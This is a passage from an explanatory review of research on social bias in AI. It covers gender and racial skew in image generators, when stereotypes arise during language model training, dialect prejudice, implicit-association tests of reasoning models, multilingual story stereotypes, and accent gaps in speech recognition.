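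A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. Amplification is then 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across all the occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4.

A gap between the model's output and its training data seems odd, because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the gap to a difference between captions and prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unexpected, as with a male nurse. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The prompts in such studies never mention gender, so they resemble only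 the captions without gender words. Among pictures captioned "engineer" without gender words, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's output.

Excluding captions with gender words reduced the average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Choosing the captions closest in wording to each prompt reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. Matching the wording matters because the same word can mean different things. For example, training captions with "president" included heads of companies and local associations, but the model tended to produce images of heads of state.

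Finally, the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification almost disappeared, at 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's amplification, since many of the captions stated which gender to show. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore explain much of the apparent exaggeration, but not all of it. After both corrections, the remaining amount varied with the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation. The team also left out occupations whose skew switched direction between the data and the output, such as a job with mostly women in the data and mostly men in the output, although users might find these errors the most striking.

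The stereotypes may also come from outside LAION's data. These versions of Stable Diffusion use part of OpenAI's CLIP to interpret prompts, and OpenAI has not published the pictures it trained CLIP on. CLIP also helped to select the training data and, in this study, labelled the gender of the faces. Its associations could affect the results at any of these stages.

### Four generations compared with the workforce

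Whether the skew came from the captions or the model makes little difference to a user who asks for a picture of an engineer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, instead compared the finished pictures with American employment data. They tested four generations of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, on ten occupations they classed as historically male and ten they classed as historically female. They made 8,000 pictures, using five prompts per occupation that did not mention gender.

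DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in the pictures as men. In the employment figures that Gupta and Brown used, the simple average of women's share across the 20 occupations is almost exactly half. Men were a majority, at 57.6%, even in the pictures of historically female jobs. For instance, women are 74% of American teachers in the employment figures but 17% of the teachers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced.

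| Model | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women against the workforce, all 20 jobs | Shortfall in the ten historically female jobs | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points | 32.5 points |
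| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points | 29.1 points |

Gupta and Brown summarise the shortfall as 20 to 46 points, which combines the averages for all the jobs (20 to 31) with those for the historically female jobs (26 to 46). They conclude that newer models are not reliably fairer, since the skew increased up to SDXL and then decreased.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, is almost 7 points closer to the workforce than version 1.5, the oldest, but no closer to an even split. It produced more women in historically female jobs, which brought it nearer to the employment data, but the last column counts a large majority of either sex as a skew. In the ten historically male jobs, about 95% of its people were still men, compared with 80% in the workforce. Its pilots were 98% male, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier models and 91% in the workforce, so some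 of the earlier models had shown more female pilots than the workforce has.

The gender labels are a weak point. One of the authors checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With so few pictures, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. DeepFace also found far more men than FairFace did in LAION-5B, so it may mislabel women as men more often than the reverse. If 14% of the pictures were of women mislabelled as men, men would still be 62% of the total, but they would no longer be a majority in the historically female jobs. The overall male skew is therefore better supported than the claim that men have become the majority in these jobs. Gaps as large as the one for teachers would remain even with that many errors.

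The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Gupta and Brown made all the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, while SDXL is designed for 1024 by 1024, so its poor result may owe something to the settings. They also used one value for guidance, which controls how strongly a prompt shapes the picture. At each step, the program makes one noise prediction with the prompt, ε₁, and one without it, ε₀, and combines them as

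ε = ε₀ + w(ε₁ − ε₀).

When *w* is 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Gupta and Brown used 7.5, which pushes pictures well beyond that prediction and usually makes them less varied, much as sharpening word probabilities makes a language model's text less varied. They acknowledge that other values of *w* can change the demographic results substantially.

Some official categories also fit poorly. "Cleaner" covers both janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and maids, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46%. But the models showed women as only 8% to 20% of cleaners, which is lower than the share in either group.

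### One picture, several verdicts

Gupta and Brown use "bias amplification" to mean a gap between the generated pictures and the workforce, while Seshadri and colleagues use it to mean a gap between the generated pictures and the training data. The two findings are compatible because they compare the pictures with different references. The table shows how much the choice of reference matters for "engineer", using Seshadri and colleagues' figure of 10% women in the generated pictures and Gupta and Brown's employment figure.

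| Reference | Women among engineers | Verdict on a model that shows 10% women |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | Exaggerates the skew by 15 points |
| Those whose captions have no gender words | 10% | Copies its data |
| American workforce, 2023 | 16% | Shows too few women, by 6 points |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50% | Shows too few women, by 40 points |

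The second row supports the argument that the model only mirrors its data, but training data can itself misrepresent the world. Here, the captions without gender words understate the share of female engineers. A developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to consider more than one row. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which might reduce the gap in the first row but would not by itself raise the share of women in the output to 16%, let alone 50%.

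Bias can also be judged against users' opinions. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's judgements of pictures from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3. Standard measures of gender and ethnic bias agreed only partly with those judgements.

### Current image generators

Auditors can compare most current generators only with outside references. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data. Stability AI said only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, was trained on a wide variety of data, including synthetic and filtered public data. Auditors can count the people in such a model's pictures, but they cannot calculate how far the pictures depart from its training data.

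The widest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), tested how 27 image generators portray people of different races. The systems dated from 2022 to 2026 and included GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. The team scored the faces with software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. In every system, faces from prompts for White people scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts for Black and Nigerian people.

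Such software may itself favour White faces, so the team also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, White people scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black people in the photographs and 0.61 higher in the generated pictures. On the other, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.74. The generators therefore widened a difference that the software already showed. The scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), so they indicate the pattern more reliably than its exact size.

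Generated faces may also affect how people judge real ones. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants. Compared with other participants, those who had seen applicants with AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to later applicants with ordinary photographs and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked generated faces that people found highly attractive, so typical ones might have a weaker effect.

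Results for gender are less uniform in recent audits. Gupta and Brown used OpenAI's GPT-image-1 to make 20 pictures of each of five occupations. About 70% of the pictures showed men, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion models, but the sample was small. All 20 construction workers were men.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each for 1,600 photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", without naming any occupation. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people White for both models, but it labelled 71% of OpenAI's as men and 94% of Google's as women. DeepFace seems to lean towards "male", so it is unlikely to have created Google's female majority.

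Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's model, which produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 28% of the time for "someone". Balestri had no access to either company's training data or methods, so he could not determine why the models differ. But LAION's datasets and Google Images both contain more men than women, and a model that copied pictures like those would not show women 94% of the time. Google's selection of data, or its later training, probably contributed to the result.

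## Language models: when stereotypes are learned and what later training changes

The Allen Institute for AI (OLMo 2) and the nonprofit EleutherAI (Pythia) release their models' training text and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test each checkpoint to find out when a stereotype appears and whether later training removes it. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints of these and related models. Stereotyped preferences appeared early in pre-training, and post-training changed them little. Current chatbots usually reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly, but studies of dialect, word associations and storytelling suggest that a model can do this and still have stereotyped preferences.

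### Following a stereotype through training

The main tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, one pair contains "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A language model gives each sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Yahia and colleagues divided the logarithm of that probability by the sentence's length, then calculated the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped version scored higher, where 50% would mean no overall preference. They used 1,677 pairs from a revised version of the CrowS-Pairs test and 2,106 from another test, StereoSet.

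The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores from the early training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each training step adjusts the parameters once, and 20,000 steps are about 1% of the model's full pre-training.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Before training | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 65 | 51% | 74% |
| Social class or occupation | 190 | 47% | 71% |
| Gender | 320 | 57% | 63% |
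| Race or colour | 508 | 53% | 57% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38% | 51% |
| Religion | 111 | 21% | 41% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 27% | 39% |
| All pairs, including types not shown | 1,677 | 46% | 58% |

The overall score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training, and then stayed roughly level.

The starting scores range from 21% to 57%, although an untrained model has learned nothing about any group. It gives nearly every token the same probability, so its score depends mainly on how the words split into tokens. The change during training is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%. The religion score, for example, doubled over 20,000 steps but remained below 50%.

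The scores rose with the model's general ability. Yahia and colleagues also tested how well each checkpoint predicted the last word of a story passage. Across the pre-training checkpoints, performance on this test correlated with the CrowS-Pairs score at about 0.9 and with the StereoSet score at 0.84. Their explanation is that a stereotype is one more pattern of co-occurrence that a model picks up while learning to predict text, as in the earlier example of "nurse" and "she".

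To check this, they counted words in samples of the models' own training text. For each pair of sentences, they used pointwise mutual information to compare the two associations:

Δ = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent).

The researchers counted two words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. If the explanation is right, models should prefer the stereotype more strongly for pairs with a larger Δ. Before training, the models showed no such relation. From 2,000 training steps onwards, the relation was positive and statistically significant in both tests for OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length.

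This is only a correlation, like the one between LAION's captions and Stable Diffusion's pictures. But it was absent in the untrained model and appeared as the model learned to predict the text, which makes some other explanations less likely.

### Changing the training text

If stereotypes come from the text, different text might produce fewer of them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data, using two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. On both, a score of 50% means a model shows no overall preference for stereotypes. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing any of the tested sources raised the score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and for religion on StereoSet.

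Quality filters had mixed effects too. When developers kept only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.70 points for one collection and fell by 1.85 for another. The StereoSet score rose for both, by 2 points and 1 point. A model trained on a 75:25 mixture of two collections had a StereoSet score of 63.5%, higher than models trained on either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%).

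Some of these differences may be chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets details such as the parameters' starting values. The standard deviation of the final scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, so two models trained on identical text can differ by one or two points. Scores for particular stereotypes varied more. The highest and lowest scores for physical appearance were 19 points apart, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap amounts to about 14 pairs.

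The comparison suggests that a developer can't count on reducing stereotypes by dropping a website with a bad reputation or tightening a general quality filter. Some other collection of text might still produce fewer stereotypes.

### What post-training leaves in place

OLMo 2's post-training used example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for answers that a program could check. The overall stereotype scores stayed roughly level throughout, but post-training might have replaced one set of associations with another of similar strength. To look inside the models, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another.

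As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers first ran the Italian sentences normally and recorded the activations. They then added random noise to the representation of "Italy", which weakened the preference for "lazy". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer. If that brought the preference back, those activations carried the association. The measure is

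effect = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy),

where each term is the strength of the model's preference for the stereotype in that run. If the preference were 0.20 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.14 after the repair, the effect would be 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. An effect of 1 means that the repair restored the whole preference, and 0 means that it did nothing.

In small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the same tokens and layers mattered for the stereotyped preference before and after post-training. Researchers then copied activations from each version into the other. This restored the preference about as well as a model's own activations did, so both versions seem to represent the association in much the same way. Post-training changed its strength only modestly. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in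 Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race became slightly weaker in all three.

Yahia and colleagues found that the post-training these three developers used left the associations mostly intact. They conclude that developers need to act during pre-training to reduce bias effectively, but this goes further than their evidence, because they did not test post-training designed specifically to remove the associations. The models were also far smaller than leading chatbots. The largest in any of the tests had 13 billion parameters, and the patched models had no more than about 1.5 billion.

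The test sentences are another weakness. One CrowS-Pairs example compares "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. A model could prefer the first because it resembles the proverb about old dogs, not because it associates age with stupidity. StereoSet contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one, and it is hard to say what harm a preference for either would do. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, OLMo 2's 1B and 7B models strongly favoured particular answer letters, so their near-zero bias scores may reflect that preference rather than an absence of stereotypes.

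A chatbot can assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still decline to endorse it when a user asks. The association matters if it affects other things the chatbot does.

### African American English in the training text

A model can form associations with a group's way of writing as well as with its name. Many, but not all, African Americans speak African American English, as do some people who are not African American. This variety of English has its own consistent rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", but only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's" (Mojarad and Tang, 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*).

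In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American English in 12 open collections of pre-training text. Their classifier assigned that label to 0.007% of documents in one collection, RedPajama. The highest share was 0.18%, in a later version of RedPajama with relatively little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million.

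Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers of the dialect checked 1,054 of the texts the classifier picked out from versions of C4, the collection Google made from a single crawl. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. The classifier may also have missed genuine examples, which this check could not detect.

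The genuine examples represent everyday speech poorly. Some were hip hop lyrics, and some texts that resembled the dialect came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of C4's texts in the dialect may reinforce harmful stereotypes and be unsuitable for a model to imitate. That figure is uncertain, because the three checkers had little agreement on which texts were suitable and agreed no more than would be expected by chance on which were stereotyped.

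Filtering makes African American English scarcer in training data. Deas and colleagues counted about 395 million documents in the version of C4 made without its blocklist of offensive words, 447,032 of them labelled as African American English. The filtered version has about 365 million, 280,604 with that label. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American English and about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans than text in African American English, especially for song lyrics and social media posts.

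### Judging writers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested what models associate with people who write in African American English. They adapted a linguistics experiment in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard English counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers asked models to predict the writer's characteristics, without mentioning race, and compared the results for the two versions. The overall results were similar with a second set of texts, where the content also differed between dialects, as it often does in real life.

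The researchers tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They compared the results with a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans which adjectives they associated with different groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. On average, the models' strongest adjectives for the dialect were more negative than those in the surveys of the 1930s.

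When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the top adjectives from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were all positive, whereas those for writers of the dialect were all negative. Both models had been through post-training with human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training widened the gap by making the explicit answers more favourable while leaving the associations with dialect unchanged. Larger models did not show less prejudice against the dialect.

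The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were on average slightly less likely to match a job to a writer of African American English. They linked the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In criminal cases, they were more likely to convict a defendant whose statement was in the dialect, and significantly more likely to choose the death penalty when such a defendant had committed first-degree murder.

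Hofmann and colleagues linked the stereotypes to African American English specifically, rather than to non-standard writing in general. Models' responses to Appalachian English, a dialect of the largely rural mountain region in the eastern United States, and to text with random errors could not account for the results. Each of eight grammatical or spelling features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", also triggered the stereotypes on its own. Such features may be too rare in training text for a model to learn much about their everyday use. Deas and colleagues' findings make this plausible, but neither study tested whether the scarcity causes the prejudice.

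The decisions were artificial and the models are now several generations old, but the results fit Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves learned associations largely in place.

### Word associations and choices between people

Dialect is one way to avoid asking a model about race directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, developed another. GPT-4 had performed well on existing tests. When BBQ's questions did not contain enough information for an answer, it correctly declined to pick a person 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead gave models a shuffled list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each. For a test on gender and science, the labels might be "girl" and "boy", and the list would be half science subjects and half humanities. The score is

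score = (share of the words labelled "girl" that are humanities) + (share of the words labelled "boy" that are sciences) − 1.

The score runs from −1, a complete reversal of the stereotype, to 1, a complete match. In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", of which five were humanities, and seven "boy", of which five were sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

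Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on all but two, those about Asian and Hispanic names. The bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

Some of the racial results may partly reflect other meanings of the labels, since English also uses "black" for bad moods and bad days. The models showed the strongest bias when the label was "black". The bias was weaker with names of African origin but did not disappear, so the double meaning cannot explain all of it.

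In a second test, the models made decisions about people. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend lower-status jobs for people with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names than for people with names common among White Americans. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, although the bias was weaker than in the word test. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

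GPT-4's answers were much less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time instead of asking for a comparison. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. A comparison forces the model to choose who studies science, so even a slight association between gender and science can decide the outcome.

Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%. However, the team measured this by putting both tasks in the same prompt. GPT-4 made its decision just after writing its word list, and may have stayed consistent with that list in a way it would not in ordinary use. The team also notes that the decisions closely resemble the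 word test, which may limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

### Models that reason before they answer

The models Bai and colleagues tested answered immediately. Many newer models first produce reasoning tokens, intermediate text that works through the problem. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test with and without this step. It ran 50 trials for each of 15 stereotypes that had produced a consistent bias in the original study.

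| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by about 69%. The changes for Google's and Meta's models were not statistically significant. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4.1 with o3, so other differences between the two models may have contributed. The Claude figures compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

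Apsel and Jones then tried neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for instance, often precedes words such as "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way, so it does not seem to suppress learned associations in general. One possible explanation is that some companies' post-training teaches models to avoid stereotypes, and that reasoning lets a model detect when it is producing one.

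By contrast, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. They found bias in all ten models they tested, with the highest average scores for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56), and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical scenarios. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since Apsel and Jones's results varied so much between companies.

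*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the implicit association test to reasoning models, measuring the number of reasoning tokens instead of reaction times. The researchers told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it a name such as "Steve". Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, argues that earlier tests looked only at the final output and so could not show what happens before it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the 2025 paper in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab.

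They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction contradicted the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight tests. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more reasoning tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype.

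Refusals differed in a similar way. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those it refused matched the usual association. OpenAI's o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of those went against the association. It was more likely to comply when told to link pleasant words with White Americans than with Black Americans. Safety training can evidently work against the usual associations or in favor of them, and a low refusal rate does not show that a model treats groups equally.

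Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training explains its reversed pattern, though they leave the cause open. Bias came up far more often in Claude's reasoning than in that of the other models whose reasoning they could read, and the implicit association test sometimes came up by name. But the test was named more often when the instruction went against the association, and in the tests on race, those were not the cases where Claude's reasoning was longest.

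It is also unclear how much the extra tokens matter. All five models used more tokens when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the test detects unusual pairings of any kind, not just prejudice against people. Because the instructions specify the right answer, using more tokens to reach it does not by itself put anyone at a disadvantage.

The comparison with human psychology is also uncertain. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of about 109,000 sessions of the human test. The analysis suggests that people's scores depend more on a deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. If so, a model that resembles humans on such a test does not necessarily have anything like a hidden prejudice. This problem affects Bai and colleagues' results less because they concern the models' answers, whatever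 the human test measures.

### Stories in ten languages

Most people don't use chatbots to sort words. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Six of the study's seven authors work at Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding faults. The stories and code are public, so others can check the results.

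Each prompt gave the main character one characteristic, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model had to make up the rest. Three other models then read each story and recorded the character's age, religion, education and so on. The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b).

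If 1% of all characters were Jewish but 9% of those working in finance were, the lift would be 9. The team kept statistically significant combinations with a lift of at least 2. It then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each combination reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted those with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 as harmful.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 benign ones, such as farmers living in the countryside. All of them disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. In twelve models' output, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. More capable models did no better, although the newest ones get almost perfect scores on BBQ.

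Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' ratings broadly agreed with the human panel's (a correlation of 0.62), and the researchers report that every model rated some of its own associations as harmful. The models tended to overestimate the harm of associations about gender and underestimate it for education, income, religion and immigration, which may be because safety work has concentrated on gender.

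Some of the harmful associations match real patterns. For example, people with low incomes have less education on average. Le Jeune and colleagues reply that repeatedly casting poor characters as uneducated can still add to the stigma. A reader who rejects that argument would count fewer of the associations as harmful, but would still have to explain why models cast Jewish characters as financiers.

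The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, even though Dutch belongs to a different language family. A few associations, including one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

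In general, a group received fewer harmful associations in languages where it was the majority and more in languages where it was a minority. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the seven languages of historically Christian regions than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers suggest that "Christian" brings to mind different people in different languages, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English.

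A company that tests its model only in English would miss many of these stereotypes, and the study probably missed some too. Its raters were all in the United Kingdom and judged the associations in English, so they may not have recognised an insult that is obvious in Hindi or Ukrainian. The ten languages also leave out sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models probably absorbed each language's stereotypes from text in that language. The number of harmful associations had no clear relation to how much training text a language has, so adding more text may not reduce them.

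## Speech recognition: why some accents and dialects are transcribed worse

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text for captions, voice assistants, dictation and medical notes. It can treat people unfairly by getting more words wrong for some groups than for others, even though it doesn't portray anyone. The harm is mainly allocative, because the groups it transcribes less accurately get a worse service.

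Many systems learn from recordings and transcripts on the web. OpenAI, for example, trained early versions of Whisper, a widely used system, on 680,000 hours of such audio. As in the earlier example of a rare dialect, errors on speech that is rare in the recordings carry little weight in training. Error rates have fallen considerably since 2020, but gaps between groups remain. Researchers cannot always tell how much of a gap comes from the way people speak and how much from the test recordings.

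### Counting errors

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with a person's transcript of the same recording. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong words (S), missing words (D) and added words (I), divided by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Speech recognition software might transcribe "she said the cold room is just on the left" as "he said the coal room is just on left side".

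| Spoken | she | said | the | cold | room | is | just | on | the | left | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | he | said | the | coal | room | is | just | on | – | left | side |

The transcript has two wrong words, one missing word and one added word. Since the speaker said ten words, the word error rate is 4/10, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

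The measure counts every error equally, although writing "he" for "she" may matter more than dropping "the". It also depends on how researchers clean up the text before comparing it. If someone says "they were, they were having a ball" and the software leaves out the repetition, two of the seven words are missing and the error rate is 29%. If the researchers first delete repetitions from both transcripts, the error rate is zero. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that companies handle such details differently. Amazon's software, for instance, kept fillers such as "um" while most of its competitors removed them, so a single cleaning rule can change the result of a comparison.

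### Gaps between groups since 2020

The best-known evidence of a racial gap comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the two sets of clips by length and by the speakers' age and gender, which left 19.8 hours of audio. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%). Black men had the highest average rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

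These averages understate how often a transcript was unusable. If a word error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, this happened with 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

Those systems are out of date, and developers have since trained larger models on far more audio. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this has closed the gaps between accents. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for the English of Vietnamese speakers.

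The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, which covers accents of the British Isles, it widened again with the latest releases, back to its long-term average of about 9 points. In the other, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers' English had a gap of 10 points.

The gaps in the other six sets may have changed even though they showed no significant trend, because with only 16 systems, a trend has to be fairly strong (a rank correlation of about 0.5 or more) to be significant. In one set, the American accent came from a single recording of one of the researchers. The recordings cover mostly non-native and British or Irish accents, so the study cannot show whether the gap for African American English has changed.

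Error rates for minority accents also varied more from one system to the next. The largest increase was 65 points, from a version of Whisper to Meta's later MMS, for English speakers from Uganda whose first language is Nkore. MMS is a separate system designed to cover more than a thousand languages, not an upgrade to Whisper, but a business that chose it because it was newer would have served these speakers much less well.

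Developers often fail to check for such problems. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 tests on English in the developers' own technical reports took accents into account. Even when a test includes accents, an average score can hide poor results on them. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, too little to affect a system's average much.

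### Absolute and relative gaps

Whether a gap has narrowed can depend on whether researchers express it as a difference or a ratio. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. The table shows the gap between Black and white speakers for six of the models, first in percentage points and then as a ratio.

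| Model | White speakers' WER | Black speakers' WER | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

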